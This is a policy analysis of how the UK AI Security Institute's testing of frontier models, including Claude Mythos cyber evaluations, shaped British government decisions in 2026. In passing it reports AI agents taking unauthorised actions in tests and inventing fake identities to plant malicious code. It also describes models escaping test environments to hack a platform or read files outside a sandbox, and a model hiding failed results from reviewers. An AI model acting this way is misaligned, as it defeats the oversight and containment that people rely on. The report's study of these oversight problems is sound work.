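AISI also reported that models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages in a row, but that changed within months. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks, one in six out of ten attempts and the other in three out of ten.

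### What the government says the testing has achieved

The UK government wrote in its factsheet on the trends report that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide how to release models, but it did not name any system or release.

In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (Beaumont, 2025). He also reported that an exercise with the security company Gray Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities. AISI and Gray Swan have published a joint paper on their methods, so outsiders can examine this work better than most, but the figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

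The boldest claim came from a junior technology minister, who told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. He gave no examples. He had been asked how AISI learns of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. On that, he said only that its work with companies and government departments allowed them to share information.

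According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the technology department's 2025–26 annual report also credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

| Claim | What it identifies | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factsheet: the trends report will inform policy decisions | An intention | Only if officials later name a decision |
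| Factsheet: findings strengthen safeguards | Product changes in general | Not without knowing which products |
| Beaumont: dozens of vulnerabilities in tests with OpenAI and Anthropic | Findings and two companies, but no fixes | Partly, if the companies confirm them |
| Beaumont: exercises and briefings helped government teams to plan | An activity, but no decision | No |
| Narayan: companies fixed many vulnerabilities before release | Product changes and two companies, but no models | Only with the companies' help |
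| Annual report: dozens of vulnerabilities found before release | Findings, but no fixes | Not from the number alone |

These claims make it very likely that AISI's testing has changed some products, especially since Anthropic has said so too. A company may gain from appearing to cooperate with a government, but it has less reason to invent flaws in its own defences. However, none of the claims identifies a government decision.

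The size of the effect is much less certain. Suppose the testers in the health minister's case report 12 jailbreaks and the developer fixes them all. If the developer's own staff would have found nine of them before release, the testers contributed only three fixes. If a criminal can easily find a thirteenth jailbreak, even those three fixes may have protected hospitals for only a few days. The count of vulnerabilities is 12 in each case, so it can't be used to tell how much the testing helped.

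AISI has good reasons to keep some details secret, since a published jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixes it. Those reasons are weaker once the attack no longer works, and AISI could then publish which model it affected, how serious it was and whether the developer already knew about it. Its trends report does not name the two systems in its jailbreak comparison, so readers cannot tell which companies had improved.

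### A documented change in a company's conduct

The best public example of a company acting on an AISI finding concerns the testing process more than a product. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, as Ticong recounts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards, so the test conditions did not resemble ordinary commercial use.

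Anthropic acknowledged the incident, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. The order of events, the company's access to the finding and its testimony all suggest that the finding influenced these changes. But Anthropic may have acted partly for other reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the company's review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

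The next model also behaved better in Anthropic's simulations, where Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Most of this improvement probably came from work already under way when AISI reported the incident, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only weeks later, which left little time to retrain a model.

### Outside assessments

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective". They point out that it has brought technical experts into government at lower salaries than companies pay, that safety groups around the world use its software, and that 10 other countries have set up similar bodies. These are real achievements that people outside AISI can check. But they rely on the department's own annual report for the claim that matters most here, about dozens of vulnerabilities, so their praise does not independently confirm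 that claim.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, The Next Web reports. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the same news by saying that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth". The two views are compatible, since a tester can be very good at finding flaws and still have no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

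MPs have struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI, which leaves them poorly placed to check claims about its secret tests. In a letter of 7 September 2026 to AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken until that week to confirm its July request for a meeting. AISI had then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. The committee wanted the meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not to audit AISI's results.

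An independent evaluation would need more than interviews with AISI and its partners. Evaluators of earlier foresight programmes often relied mostly on interviews and could not always confirm what project teams told them. An auditor could compare AISI's private reports with the companies' own test records and the dates of their fixes. The case for influence would be strong if a flaw was new to the company and the fix followed within days. If the company had already logged the flaw, AISI's report may only have sped up the repair.

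### Access by invitation: Claude Mythos 5.1

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Leading developers had let it test their systems anyway, and in April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

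Anthropic did not directly explain the decision. In its launch post, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to other US and international partners as quickly as possible.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to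 Bloomberg.

That policy does not fully explain the case. AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations after a government review. It had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Astra came out in the same week as Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the Americans only wanted to go first, and had finished with the other two models in time but not with Mythos 5.1.

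Anthropic's pause on some external cyber tests after the August incident could also have played a part, but the company did not exclude all outsiders. Its system card for Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's tests and risks, describes how an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it. The American government's wishes are therefore the more likely reason, though it is unclear whether the White House had made its request by 1 September.

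Even a short delay can deprive AISI of its main way of changing products. It can still report flaws after release, and the developer can repair a closed model because it runs on computers the developer controls. But by then people are already using the model, and the developer can no longer hold it back until the repair is ready. The immediate danger was smaller with Mythos 5.1 because only approved American organisations could use it. The public version, Fable 5.1, used the same underlying model but blocked more of its abilities.

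British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought Washington might see a British-led network with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

The restriction was brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the restoration of access. The quick reversal weakens McBride's prediction, but the problem remains because the British government had no legal means of getting the models while the request stood.

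In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in the rules on AI. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would help AISI less with models released only in the United States, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

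## Prompting immediate action: the Claude Mythos Preview evaluation

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. AISI published its own test results six days later, and British ministers cited them in an open letter to business leaders two days after that. The sequence closely resembles the health minister's case and is probably the best candidate on the public record for a government's instrumental use of a test result. But financial regulators in three countries were already discussing the model before AISI published anything, so its results cannot explain everything governments did that month.

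### What AISI tested and found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

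The other kind, a cyber range, is a mock network that an attacker can take over only by completing many steps in a row. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

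Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come before them. Both ranges also favoured the attacker. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

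AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had run cyber tests since 2023 and added harder ones as models improved. If AISI had started testing in April 2026, ministers would have known from the model's score of 73% that it was good at hacking, but not whether it was better than models criminals could already use. Anthropic's own evidence had the same weakness. The company reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. But the security firm Aisle had reproduced some of these findings with older, cheaper models, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.

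### From 7 to 22 April

| Date | What happened | Had AISI published? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; American officials meet bank chiefs in Washington | No |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets the country's major banks | No |
| 12 April | The Financial Times reports urgent talks among British financial regulators | No |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its evaluation | Yes |
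| 15 April | Two British ministers write to business leaders and cite AISI | Yes |
| 21 April | Ofcom writes to operators of essential services and cites AISI and the ministers | Yes |
| 22 April | A British financial sector group declares the industry prepared | Yes |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They met the bank CEOs on the day Anthropic announced the model, which suggests they already knew about it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, dates the first leak of information about the model to some time after 20 March.

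A central bank spokesperson confirmed to Karadeglija (2026) that a standing group of Canadian officials and banks discussed the model that Friday. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were talking to banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, about weaknesses that Anthropic's model had exposed.

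Liz Kendall, the technology secretary responsible for AISI, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, addressed their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), to companies of every size and sector. They warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required a few highly skilled criminals. They also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its own cyber programme the night before, as a sign that the threat was not limited to one company.

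Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to companies that the law treats as operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), told them to assess the risks from frontier models and take suitable action under their existing duties.

On 22 April the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together British banks, insurers, financial authorities and the NCSC, met to discuss the new models. James (2026) quotes its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, as saying that the industry "is prepared for these developments". This sounds much calmer than the ministers' letter, but both could be right, because banks had worked on cyber resilience with their regulators for over a decade, while many of the businesses receiving the letter had not. However, a central bank has a reason to reassure the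 public about banks, so the statement is weak evidence that the banks were ready.

### How the findings changed as officials passed them on

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, also relies on AISI's tests. The table compares how the report, AISI and the two letters describe those tests.

| Text | How it describes the advance | Does it mention that the test networks had no defenders? |
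|---|---|---|
| AISI, 13 April | "a step up over previous frontier models" | Yes |
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | "substantially more capable" at cyber offence | No |
| Black, 21 April | "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities | No |
| Bank of England, July | "a clear step up from earlier models" | Yes |

AISI's published evaluation contains neither "substantially" nor "incrementally". Black attributed her wording to AISI, but it is closer to the ministers' letter. Both letters compare Mythos Preview with any model AISI had "previously assessed", a phrase not found in the evaluation. Ofcom's staff probably worked from the ministers' letter, or from a briefing that both they and the ministers had received, and someone changed the adverb.

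Each adverb fits part of the results. AISI had reported "continued improvement" in capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" in multi-step attacks. But a telecoms company that read only Ofcom's sentence might think the new model was a small advance. In the next sentence of the letter, Ofcom calls it "a clear escalation in capability", so the company would have to guess which description Ofcom meant.

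In their letter, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. The published evaluation contains no doubling time. AISI explained its estimate a month later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Like the eight-month figure from 2025, the estimate covers only the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI sets the same computing limit per task for every model so that old and new results are comparable, and fits a curve to the best models' scores over time. In February 2026, before it reported on Mythos Preview, AISI privately estimated that task length at this level of reliability had doubled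 every 4.7 months since late 2024.

Task length grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months (the old estimate), 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 8 if it doubles every four months. Changing 4.7 to four therefore makes a year's growth look about a third larger. The ministers also wrote "capabilities", although AISI had measured only one narrow set of cyber tasks, so a reader could think that AI was improving at this pace in everything.

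The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. AISI later reported that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both beaten the February trend by a wide margin, so four months could be more accurate than 4.7. AISI did not know whether the two models had started a new, faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure how much better it was.

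Whatever its origin, the figure is good evidence that the ministers had private access to AISI's work. Like the eleven-hour interval, it is too specific to have come from general concern about AI, and AISI did not publish a doubling time close to it until 13 May. The government updated the web version of the letter on 22 April, but the claim was evidently in the original, because Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes someone who repeated it in response to "today's letter".

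Mythos Preview did worse on long attacks than on isolated tasks, but its lead over other models was larger on long attacks. Journalists reported different parts of this result. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, described the model as powerful on isolated tasks and weaker on long attacks. The Next Web, relying on a second-hand account, reported that it was similar to its rivals on isolated tasks and stronger than them on long attacks.

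Specialists also changed details. Aldasoro and colleagues gave Mythos Preview's success rate on expert tasks as 68.6% instead of 73%, possibly because they drew on a later AISI post about GPT-5.5. They also wrote that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that models process, and calculated that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. AISI capped each attempt at the same number of tokens, so they may have mistaken the test's limit for the amount an attack needs.

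The Bank of England used the findings most carefully. It reprinted AISI's chart of the trend, explained that the tests might understate what models can do, and warned that success against an undefended network did not prove that a model could beat a well-defended one. The Bank had more space than the ministers and had waited three months, but the ministers could have included the warning about well-defended networks in one sentence.

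### What governments asked people to do

Kendall and Jarvis asked every business to do three things. The first was to have its board discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse its response to a serious attack. The second was to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as updated software. The third was to follow the NCSC's advice and join its free warning service. The ministers wrote that these were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

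AISI had given similar advice at the end of its evaluation, including regular security updates, strong access controls and Cyber Essentials. This overlap is poor evidence of influence because the NCSC had been recommending these measures for years. Ofcom likewise pointed companies to the NCSC's existing framework for essential services, though it promised to contact them again to check their progress.

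Existing advice can still be the right response. A model that exploits unpatched software makes installing patches more urgent. If the letter persuaded boards to follow the advice in May instead of the next year, the tests could have prevented attacks without adding anything to the advice. Nobody has published a count of the boards that acted on the letter.

On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA gave financial firms more detailed instructions. They told firms to prepare to fix large numbers of flaws faster and more often, to check software from outside suppliers, and to consider automated defences. They added in a footnote that their statement, which does not name AISI, was "not intended to introduce new expectations". In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group issued guidance that also combined earlier advice from industry and public authorities (Financial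 Institutions News, *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, 2026).

In July, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee about the Bank's response. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, listed the joint statement, the guidance, a webinar and meetings with firms, including one that AISI attended in May. He did not list a new rule. If the Bank does introduce one, it will most likely come from a planned consultation on how firms manage cyber risk, which Bailey said would consider frontier AI.

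On 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement, the Bank had told the same committee that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests of the financial system. His letter shows that by July the Bank thought those tests should probably give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The announcement and what followed therefore seem to have changed the emphasis of work the Bank had already started.

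The clearest later use of AISI's findings is in the *Financial Stability Report*, where the Bank of England combined them with evidence from companies and the NCSC to judge how much AI had increased the risk to the financial system. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) concludes that rapid progress had significantly increased the risks and endorses the joint statement. This is good evidence of conceptual use. It also had practical consequences inside the Bank, since Bailey told the Treasury Committee that AI had risen "up the league table very rapidly" when explaining how the Bank divided its staff between risks.

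Other events also affected regulators over those months. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, observed that British officials sharpened their warnings after an American export block disrupted access to Mythos and other models. Officials who learned in June that British banks might lose their best defensive tools had a new reason for concern beyond AISI's tests.

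### Would governments have acted without the evaluation?

The published evaluation came too late to have caused the first meetings in Washington, Ottawa and London. Anthropic had already announced that its model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that was enough to alarm bank regulators. Cyber risk was already one of their main concerns. In a Bank of England survey conducted before the announcement, 82% of respondents named cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system.

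Bailey's testimony also suggests that the company's announcement was the trigger. He wrote that the Bank had focused on the subject "since the release" of Mythos, and told the Treasury Committee that the model "really kicked this off". As evidence of how much models had improved, he cited AISI's tests and a conversation with Anthropic's chief executive. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to his request to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities.

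AISI could still have influenced the British meetings in private, perhaps by warning officials before 7 April. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that AISI had tested the model before deployment and was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister. But British financial regulators do not seem to have moved faster than the others. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group discussed the model twelve days after its Canadian counterpart, at a meeting it had already scheduled.

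Canada is a useful comparison because its regulators learned of the same announcement but had no tester of their own inside the project. They met the banks within three days. Before the end of April, the Canadian banking regulator had also published a bulletin calling frontier AI "a transformation to the threat environment" (OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026)) and written to company executives. The comparison with Britain is fair only until 13 April, because Canadian officials could read AISI's results after that. Canada's response in those first six days suggests that financial regulators did not need an independent test before they called a meeting.

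Bessent and Powell could rely on a company's claims when they privately warned a few bank chiefs, because they had little to lose if the claims were exaggerated. The ministers took a greater risk by warning every business in the country, especially as Anthropic could gain from the publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier had called the announcement "very much a PR play", and David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, had repeatedly questioned Anthropic's claims. AISI's tests gave ministers independent evidence for the company's claims and showed their limits. The law firm comment Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* credits AISI with confirming part of what Anthropic had claimed and with calming the most extreme fears.

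Kendall and Jarvis also used the findings to promote AISI, writing that it gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment". This use was partly symbolic. But the private figure in their letter shows that somebody had briefed them or their officials on more than the published results, which they would not have needed if they had only wanted a famous name to cite.

Without AISI, ministers would still have had good evidence from the model's users within weeks, though not a comparison with three years of earlier tests. In May, Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its usual number, and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported an unusually large batch of flaws that AI models had found in its code.

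The evaluation therefore very likely supplied the main evidence in the ministers' letter, and it probably allowed them to send it earlier and to more people. Ministers or the NCSC would probably have issued some kind of warning that spring anyway. Since the letter asked businesses only for measures the government already recommended, AISI's most plausible direct effect was to make an existing request urgent a few weeks sooner.

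## Advising a prime minister: the November 2026 letter and the missing British AI law

In April 2026, two British ministers used AISI's test results to urge businesses to follow existing security advice. Passing a law is a much bigger step, and Britain still had no law on frontier AI in November 2026. By then, AISI had been testing frontier models for three years, and Labour had been in office for more than two, after promising to regulate the companies that make them.

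It is hard to test for influence on a decision nobody has taken, because there is no text to compare with the testers' reports. But the missing law suggests a limit to what testing can achieve. AISI had found that models could hack small networks and that experts could get past every safeguard. Either ministers did not think these results called for a law, or something else mattered more to them.

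### The promised law

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it intended to legislate but did not name a bill. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

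The government then postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, the newspaper reported, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. None of these reasons depends on how dangerous AISI had found the models.

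Members of Parliament began to press harder in September 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised the incident in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

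The government's answer was noncommittal. Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 13 October, Byrne's committee questioned AISI and senior officials. Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

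Weiss described politicians who cite research in progress as a reason not to act yet. Narayan's letter has a similar effect, but he did not refer to AISI or to any unfinished study. It reads more like a letter from a government that had not made up its mind.

AISI was not publicly asking for a law either. On 12 October, it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. Civil servants usually leave calls for legislation to ministers, and AISI also had reason to hold back because it depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Voluntary testing may even have worked well enough to make a law seem less urgent, though this is conjecture.

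California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025 without a testing body of its own, using an expert report that relied heavily on published research and on evidence from companies. Britain had much better access to unreleased models but passed no such law. Government testing is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation. California's governor had asked for advice on what rules to adopt, whereas AISI's main job was to find out what models could do.

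### Ten gaps and where they came from

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

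The committee recommended specific measures for each gap, but thought Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. One reason for a convention is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British law alone could not control what they build and use internally.

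AISI gave evidence to the committee, but it was probably not the source of the report's main warning. The committee wrote that frontier models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It supported a nearly identical sentence with answers numbered between 6 and 23 in its oral evidence. Those answers most likely came from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who spoke first at the hearing on 13 October, while AISI appeared only on the last panel. The committee also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and a warning from the head of MI5 about hostile actors' interest in AI.

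In its summary, the committee presents AISI mainly as an institution whose access to models needs legal protection. AISI's work influenced this position, because MPs would be unlikely to ask for statutory testing powers if they thought the tests were useless. But this is different from an AISI finding persuading them that AI was dangerous.

### What AISI told the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter. On the afternoon of 30 November, he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published the letter.

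The argument of de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, has roughly four steps:

1. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
2. If AI systems take over more of this work, development could accelerate while people become less able to monitor those systems.
3. Nobody has a method that ensures a model consistently does what its developers intend, and there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.
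4. AI capabilities could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and this could cause significant harm.

The extreme case of the second step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell said it was "highly uncertain" whether this could happen. They said they believed their own conclusion but were also "highly uncertain" of it.

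The third step is easy to misread, because a lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work is not evidence that they will fail. An engineer who has never tested a bridge with heavy lorries doesn't know whether it will hold them, so the sensible response is to test it before opening it to lorries. The letter's reasoning supports precautions of that kind more than it supports any particular prediction.

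*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first step. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The companies supplied these figures, so AISI was partly passing on information that Burnham could also get from them directly.

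AISI's own tests gave evidence that monitoring was difficult. According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Companies that rely on AI to supervise other AI would need a more reliable supervisor. The model also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

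Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, adds that AISI had again reported its estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks was doubling. These estimates are useful background, but they show only that models are improving at hacking, not how close AI is to building its own successors.

### What happened to the uncertainty

Burnham read out both passages in which the directors called themselves or their subject "highly uncertain". After quoting the letter on recursive self-improvement, he added his own judgement that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

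*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, then attributed these words to AISI by presenting them as coming from the letter. A reader of that story would think government scientists had judged recursive self-improvement to be much closer, but in the passage Burnham quoted, they had said they did not know whether it would happen.

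The government's press release also dropped the caveat. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but omits the words "highly uncertain". The statement about existential risk at Bletchley had lost its caveat in the same way. Burnham did publish the letter, however, so readers could find the caveats within the hour.

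### What Burnham announced, and how much of it was new

Burnham set out four principles, or guardrails, for an international agreement:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage those risks.
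- AI for good: the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The prime minister wanted the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them. He also announced measures on cyber security and a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Much of this had started before the letter arrived.

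| Announcement of 30 November | What came before the letter |
|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda, with a Manchester Compact | Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda |
| International standards from AISI | Burnham had committed to work on standards on 22 September, and AISI described its plans on 12 October |
| Four guardrails | The September commitment covered security and transparency, and the Commons committee had made similar proposals |
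| Cabinet committee on AI | First announced on 30 November |
| AISI's expertise offered to other countries | Extended AISI's existing work with allied governments |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence | Already in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already before Parliament, but a promised review of whether it should cover government services was new |
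| Review of all departments' cyber defences | A response to an attack the week before |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December, so officials must already have been drafting it |

The bill in this package requires energy, health and water services, data centres and IT providers to protect themselves better and to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is not the AI law that Labour promised in 2024, and it leaves cooperation by the developers of frontier models voluntary.

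### The other causes

In Byrne's transcript, Burnham is also unusually direct about why he acted. He told MPs that the intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and he connected it with a rise in cyber attacks. All of these could have influenced him, but they explain different parts of what he announced.

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and was due to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI soon afterwards. AISI's letter is dated 29 November. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry had said "intervention is needed" and were themselves worried by the pace of development. The New York Times reports that the same three men met Rishi Sunak in 2023, and that Sunak remembered them as surprised by how fast AI was improving. Both prime ministers therefore heard similar warnings from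 the same companies before announcing new plans for AI.

AISI's agreement made the companies' warning more credible, as its tests had done for Anthropic's claims in April. But AISI's opinion was not fully independent, because AISI had used the companies' figures on automated research.

Burnham did not name the other leaders he had spoken to, so their influence is hard to assess, but he did call "guardrails" President Trump's phrase. This suggests that he chose at least some of his language to appeal to the American government, whose support a G20 agreement would need.

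The cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, forced services offline the week before the hearing. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was still under way. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack is the most likely cause of the review of departments' defences, and it probably made his audience more receptive to the rest of what he said.

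A stolen password or a broken benefits system shows that criminals can misuse AI, but provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon build better AI without human help. Such incidents are therefore a poor explanation for his emphasis on recursive self-improvement. AISI and the companies are much more likely sources. The subject was also in the news. Byrne, who asked the question, described an "urgent debate over the past month" about companies using AI to improve AI.

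Byrne's committee had published its report 12 days earlier, and he told Burnham that the four principles "echo a lot of the principles" in it. The table compares the two sets of principles.

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest match in Burnham's announcements |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None |
| Legal powers to access models | An offer of evaluation by AISI, without legal powers |
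| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts who check how developers manage risks |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
| Evidence of safety before release | None |
| Mandatory incident reports | Developers who are quick to report incidents |
| Powers to restrict or halt a release | None |
| Safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | Models kept away from bad actors |
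| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

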